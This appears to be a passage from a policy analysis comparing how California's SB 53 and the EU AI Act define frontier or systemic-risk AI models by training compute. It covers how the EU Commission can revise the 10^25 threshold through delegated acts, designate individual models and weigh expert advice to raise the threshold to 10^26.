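Newsom said he would ideally like the Legislature to act in a special session, and that this would let the new laws take effect immediately. Under the constitution, only bills with an urgency clause or another exception would do so. Ordinary bills from a special session take effect on the 91st day after the session ends. If a special session ended on March 1, 2027, its ordinary bills would take effect on May 31, still seven months before bills from the regular session.

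The governor's proclamation also sets the subjects of a special session, and lawmakers can pass bills only on those subjects. A proclamation about "frontier AI safety" would probably allow new definitions, while one limited to emergency shutdowns might not. According to Wolffe, Becerra would probably make the decision, because the new Legislature was not due to be sworn in until December 7.

Lawmakers will also have to decide whether to change the definitions in the same bill as the new duties. Combining them would make clear which companies would face the heavier rules. But CSIS found that disagreements over definitions and scope have significantly hindered AI legislation, and that the most ambitious state bills have failed while modest ones have passed. A separate bill to add a spending test or clarify the rule on fine-tuning might pass more easily, and would not depend on the larger bill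 passing.

If the larger bill passed first and used the existing terms, its new duties would apply only to companies that the current definitions cover. Lawmakers who wanted independent verifiers to inspect efficient models below the compute threshold would have to change the definition of "frontier model" or write a separate test for that duty.

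## How does the European Union update its compute threshold?

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can change the compute threshold in the EU AI Act without a new law. The threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. The Commission has said it is reviewing the figure, but no change was known as of early December 2026. It can also apply the Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI models to an individual model below the threshold. No California agency has an equivalent power.

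### How the AI Act classifies a model

The AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", a category much like California's foundation models. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations. Every developer of such a model (a "provider" in the Act) must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

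The European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of July 27, 2026) places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The compute threshold belongs to the first route. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, but the provider can try to show that it should be exempt. In California, by contrast, a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model regardless of any evidence about what it can do.

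The European Union counts a somewhat broader range of computing than California does. Recital 111, in the AI Act's introductory text, includes computing used to generate synthetic training data as well as pretraining and fine-tuning. The distilled 40-billion-parameter student model described earlier would still fall well below 10^25 floating-point operations.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that its model will meet it. According to a recital cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons, providers should know in advance whether a model will meet the test, because they plan training and allocate compute up front. A company that commits its chips to a run of 4 × 10^25 operations therefore can't wait until the run ends to report it.

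The provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary, the arguments should rest on the model's capabilities. If they are not good enough, the Commission must reject them, and the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

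Because the European threshold creates only a presumption, the carmaker from the earlier example could submit test results showing that its outdated model was far behind the most advanced ones and ask for an exemption. In California, the same model would still make it a frontier developer.

This is difficult because the arguments accompany a notification that may be due before training starts, when there is no model to test. The carmaker could compare its planned model with existing ones, but its best evidence would come months later.

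The first route also doesn't strictly require 10^25 operations. Article 51 refers to capabilities "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies", so a model trained with less could qualify on test results alone. Kimi K2.5 is an obvious candidate. But the Act doesn't specify which tests to use or what score is enough, so a provider is unlikely to volunteer for the extra duties.

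### Designating a single model

Under the second route, the Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give the facts and its reasons, but the Commission decides what to do.

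Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text and images
- test results, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
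- the number of registered end users

A model doesn't have to meet all seven criteria. For models that run AI agents, autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", according to a European Commission FAQ. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations that could carry out long hacking tasks unaided might qualify on its test results, even with few users.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, published a study proposing that the number of people using a model could be a key indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Under that approach, a fairly ordinary model with 200 million users could pose a greater systemic risk than a stronger model that few people had tried. SB 53 has no such measure, and the Department could not easily recommend one because the law targets models at the frontier.

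After six months, a designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but it must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A provider that thinks the designation was unlawful from the start can challenge it in the EU's courts.

The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to confidentiality. With such a list, outsiders would know which models the law covers, which they can only guess in California. But neither a list nor a designation decision appears to be public yet.

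### What the Commission may change

Article 51(3) provides that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a binding measure by which the Commission changes or adds to the less important parts of a law. The Commission may also add benchmarks and indicators for judging a model's capabilities.

The article gives two examples of developments that could justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it. The Commission can raise or lower it, whereas the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would allow only increases.

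The European Commission may be able to do more than replace one number. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, suggests that a delegated act could change the threshold, add others, or both. For example, the Commission might keep 10^25 and add a presumption for any model that reaches a given score on a set of tests. This reading is plausible because Article 51(3) covers benchmarks as well as thresholds, but a company covered only because of a new type of threshold could argue that a power to "amend" the thresholds doesn't include creating new types.

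The Commission may also use delegated acts under Article 52 to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII. For example, it could add a measure based on downloads if the number of registered users turned out to be a poor measure of how widely open-weight models are used, since people can run these models without registering.

### From draft to binding rule

Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each of the 27 member states before adopting a delegated act, but it does not have to follow their advice. The Commission also normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.

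Once the European Commission adopts the act, it must notify the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. They then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three months, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The act enters into force if neither objects in that time, or earlier if both say they won't object.

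Either the European Parliament or the Council can block the act by objecting to it, but neither can amend it. If Parliament thought a new threshold of 10^26 was too high and wanted 5 × 10^25, it would have to block the act and hope that the Commission then adopted a lower threshold.

The EU's rule favors changes to the threshold. Under the EU treaty, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. If most members of Parliament ignore the issue, the new threshold takes effect unless the Council objects. In California, by contrast, a bill fails if most legislators ignore it.

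Vetoes are rare, but in 2019 the Council blocked a delegated act on communication between vehicles, which critics said favored Wi-Fi over mobile networks. A compute threshold could provoke a similar dispute if governments thought it favored particular companies or ways of building models.

If the Commission published a finished draft on January 11, 2027, comments would close on February 8. If revising and translating the text took another month, the Commission could adopt the act on March 8. The new threshold could then apply from about June 8, or September 8 if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. The process would take around five months, or eight with the extension, not counting the technical work needed to choose a number.

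The Commission holds this power for five years from August 1, 2024, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, and must report on it at least nine months before the term ends, or by about November 2028. The power then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before it expires. Either can also revoke it at any time. Revocation would leave existing delegated acts in force, so if the Commission had already raised the threshold to 10^26, it would stay there until legislators changed it.

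### Why the treaty limits delegated acts

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to delegate only the power to supplement or amend its "non-essential elements". The law must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. These limits are meant to stop Parliament and the Council, which make EU legislation, from handing the main political choices to a body that voters do not elect directly.

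The EU's Court of Justice developed the principle in earlier cases. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, quotes a ruling that the essential rules "must be laid down in the basic legislation and may not be delegated". That ruling, Parliament v Council (2012), concerned patrols at the EU's sea borders. The Council had used an implementing power to set rules on stopping, boarding and searching ships and on where to take the people found aboard. The Court annulled the rules because they involved political choices and could seriously interfere with fundamental rights, so they needed full legislation.

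Raising the AI Act's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 looks much more like a detail. Legislators had already decided what duties to impose, that these should fall on the most advanced models, and that the threshold should change with the state of the art. The Commission would be adjusting the measure they chose. It could not use the same power to require a license before training, or to extend the systemic-risk duties to film-recommendation software, because either would change the basic choices legislators made in the law.

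Cases between these are harder to judge. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 10^23, it would presume that practically every general-purpose model was among the most advanced, and a court might well find that it had abolished the distinction between the two. Replacing compute with the number of users would be easier to defend because Annex XIII lists that criterion, but it belongs to the part of the Act that requires a separate decision on each model.

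### How the Commission has used its power

No delegated act changing the threshold, or published draft of one, was known as of early December 2026. By May, the Commission had noted on its general-purpose AI page that the threshold "is currently under review", but it gave no timetable or proposed figure.

The Commission has so far relied on guidelines, which it can issue without giving Parliament or the Council a veto. Its July 2025 guidelines address the question about fine-tuning that SB 53 leaves open. As a rough rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The retailer described earlier would use far less.

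Of the two companies that build a model in stages, the second would not become a provider on this test, because its training adds only 22% to the first's compute. The first company's model is already above 10^25, so it would be presumed to pose systemic risk. By contrast, neither company has any duties in California on the own-compute reading of SB 53.

The Commission's guidelines can't change the threshold, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the guidelines carry more weight than an interpretation by the California Department of Technology would, because the Commission also enforces these rules. A company that follows the guidelines can reasonably expect the Commission not to fine it for doing so.

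The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on August 2, 2026, and sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* reported that the Commission's priorities for 2026 focused on procedural rules for general-purpose models, supervised test environments called sandboxes, and the AI Office's market-surveillance role. The office may reasonably have left the threshold for later while it set up its procedures.

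The AI Office also has few people to evaluate models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible had 36 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives an official figure of more than 40 in the AI safety unit, out of over 140 in the office. Either figure amounts to about one official for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI listed in mid-2025 as trained with more than 10^25 operations.

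The European Parliament and the Council could have changed the threshold themselves when they amended the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They added new delegated powers to Article 97 but kept the terms of the Commission's power to update the threshold, and they left Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII unchanged. Leaving 10^25 in place doesn't show that they thought it was right, since they had already given the Commission the job of updating it. They also required the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the usual budget procedure.

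Judging by the Omnibus, ordinary legislation can also be fairly quick when there is a deadline. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, just over eight months later. A delegated act with an extended objection period takes about as long. But legislators were hurrying to postpone duties that would otherwise have applied in August, and the original AI Act took more than three years.

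### What outside experts advised

The most detailed public advice on the threshold comes from a study for the Joint Research Centre. The European Commission (2025) announced it in October 2025, along with five other studies by the same pool of outside experts. The experts' work had also informed the July guidelines, but the studies do not represent the Commission's position.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the threshold be raised from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced. Projections suggested that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 by 2026, far more than the regulator could examine closely.

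They acknowledged that improving algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, but preferred not to keep lowering it to match a fixed level of capability, because it would then cover large numbers of old models. Their approach was to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grew, and to use other regulatory tools for capabilities that had come to require little compute.

The study compares three methods for later updates. A formula, such as the one-tenth rule discussed earlier, adjusts the threshold automatically but makes planning harder. Reviews at fixed dates allow proper consultation, but companies might time their projects around them. Continuous assessment by an expert body can respond faster, though a change may surprise companies. All three methods give leading laboratories a reason to reveal or hide information to influence the result.

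Erben and colleagues leaned toward continuous assessment, because permanent staff would build up expertise, and suggested a formal review twice a year. They calculated that a threshold set for six months should allow for the largest training runs to double in size in that time. They also proposed publishing a projected range for future thresholds, so that a company planning a six-month run would know roughly what threshold would apply when it finished.

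The study's recommended threshold of 10^26 has a serious weakness. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is right, that threshold would have removed the presumption from OpenAI's flagship model two months after its release. The study argues that the threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate models below it. That is reasonable for an occasional exception, but if several of the world's best models were below the threshold, the Commission would have to keep finding them and deciding each case. This would use up much of the staff time that a higher threshold was supposed to save.

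Raising the figure to 10^26 would also give the European Union the same threshold as California, New York and Illinois. A developer could then use one figure to judge whether a new training run was likely to be covered in all four places, although the rules for counting compute would still differ.

### California and the European Union compared

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Legislature, usually with the governor's signature; the Department only recommends | The Commission, after consulting national experts |
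| What may change | Anything in the three definitions | Thresholds, benchmarks and indicators, and the Annex XIII criteria; no essential elements |
| Trigger | A report every January 1, but no duty to act on it | A duty to amend "when necessary", with no date |
| Veto | The governor; two-thirds of each house can override | Parliament or the Council, within three months, or six if extended |
| Shortest realistic time | About four months with an urgency clause; otherwise the following January | About five months from a finished draft |
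| Single models | No designation and no exemption | The Commission can designate a model; a provider can try to rebut the presumption |
| If nobody acts | The definitions stay as they are, and the Department reports again the next year | 10^25 remains, but the Commission can still designate models |

A California bill with an urgency clause could take effect slightly before a European delegated act, but it would need a two-thirds vote in both houses. The Commission needs no vote in favor, which is probably a bigger advantage than speed for a technical change that few politicians care about.

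The Commission has no deadline for updating the threshold, though. It must review the AI Act's list of high-risk uses every year, according to an FAQ reproduced by ITM (2025), but neither the FAQ nor Article 51(3) gives a schedule for reviewing the compute threshold. The California Department of Technology must at least review the state's threshold of 10^26 operations every year.

### What the European power is worth

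The Commission's record so far shows that an agency with the power to update a law may not use it. Article 51(3), which gives the Commission that power, has been in force since August 2024. Since then, developers have learned to build leading models with much less compute, and outside experts have recommended raising the threshold tenfold, but the Commission has left it at 10^25.

The delay is defensible. The duties for these models began to apply only in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, so the Commission had little experience of how the threshold worked. If it had changed the threshold early, it might have had to change it again. Since there is evidence for both lowering and raising the threshold, an official could also honestly conclude that neither was clearly "necessary".

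The word "necessary" makes the duty hard to enforce. Pinsent Masons describes Article 51(3) as a statutory duty, and EU law allows a government to sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden did so when the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for a delegated act setting criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones. The EU's General Court ruled for Sweden in 2015, but the Commission adopted the criteria only in September 2017, almost four years late. Because Article 51(3) has no fixed deadline like the one in the chemicals law, a government suing over the compute threshold would have to prove that a change had become necessary, and the Commission could reasonably reply that it had not.

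Designation is the more useful part of the European system because it lets the Commission cover a single model without also covering every other model trained with the same amount of compute, which no compute threshold can do. Epoch AI's estimates put Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 below even the EU's threshold, which is lower than California's. The Commission could still designate either one, while California would have to amend its definition to cover them.

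CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticizes the EU's thresholds as a significant shift away from technological neutrality, the idea that a law should treat products alike regardless of the techniques used to make them. The Commission can partly address this by designating models based on their capabilities and use, but it must choose to do so for each model.

The European Union's more flexible approach gives developers less certainty than SB 53 does. A company planning a training run of 6 × 10^24 operations knows that it will have no duties under SB 53. In Europe, the Commission might designate the model after release if it turned out to be unusually capable or popular, and the company would then have to assess systemic risks for a product already on the market. It could reduce the chance of a surprise designation by testing the model early and talking to the AI Office,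 but a small company may not realize that its model is unusually capable until customers have discovered it.

Designation also gives one institution a lot of discretion. The Commission decides which models to designate, rules on providers' rebuttals and enforces the duties. Parliament and the Council can veto its delegated acts but not its decisions about particular models. The courts are the main check on those decisions, and a case could easily last longer than the model stays at the frontier.

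The Commission has much better information than the Department. According to Erben and colleagues, every provider of a general-purpose model must document its training compute and give the AI Office relevant information on request. They suggested asking providers for two estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the number of parameters and training tokens, and investigating any case where the two differed by more than a factor of ten. The Commission could use these figures to count how many models would exceed 5 × 10^25 or 10^26 before choosing a new threshold. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report their training compute, so the Department has to rely on public estimates and what companies choose to tell it.
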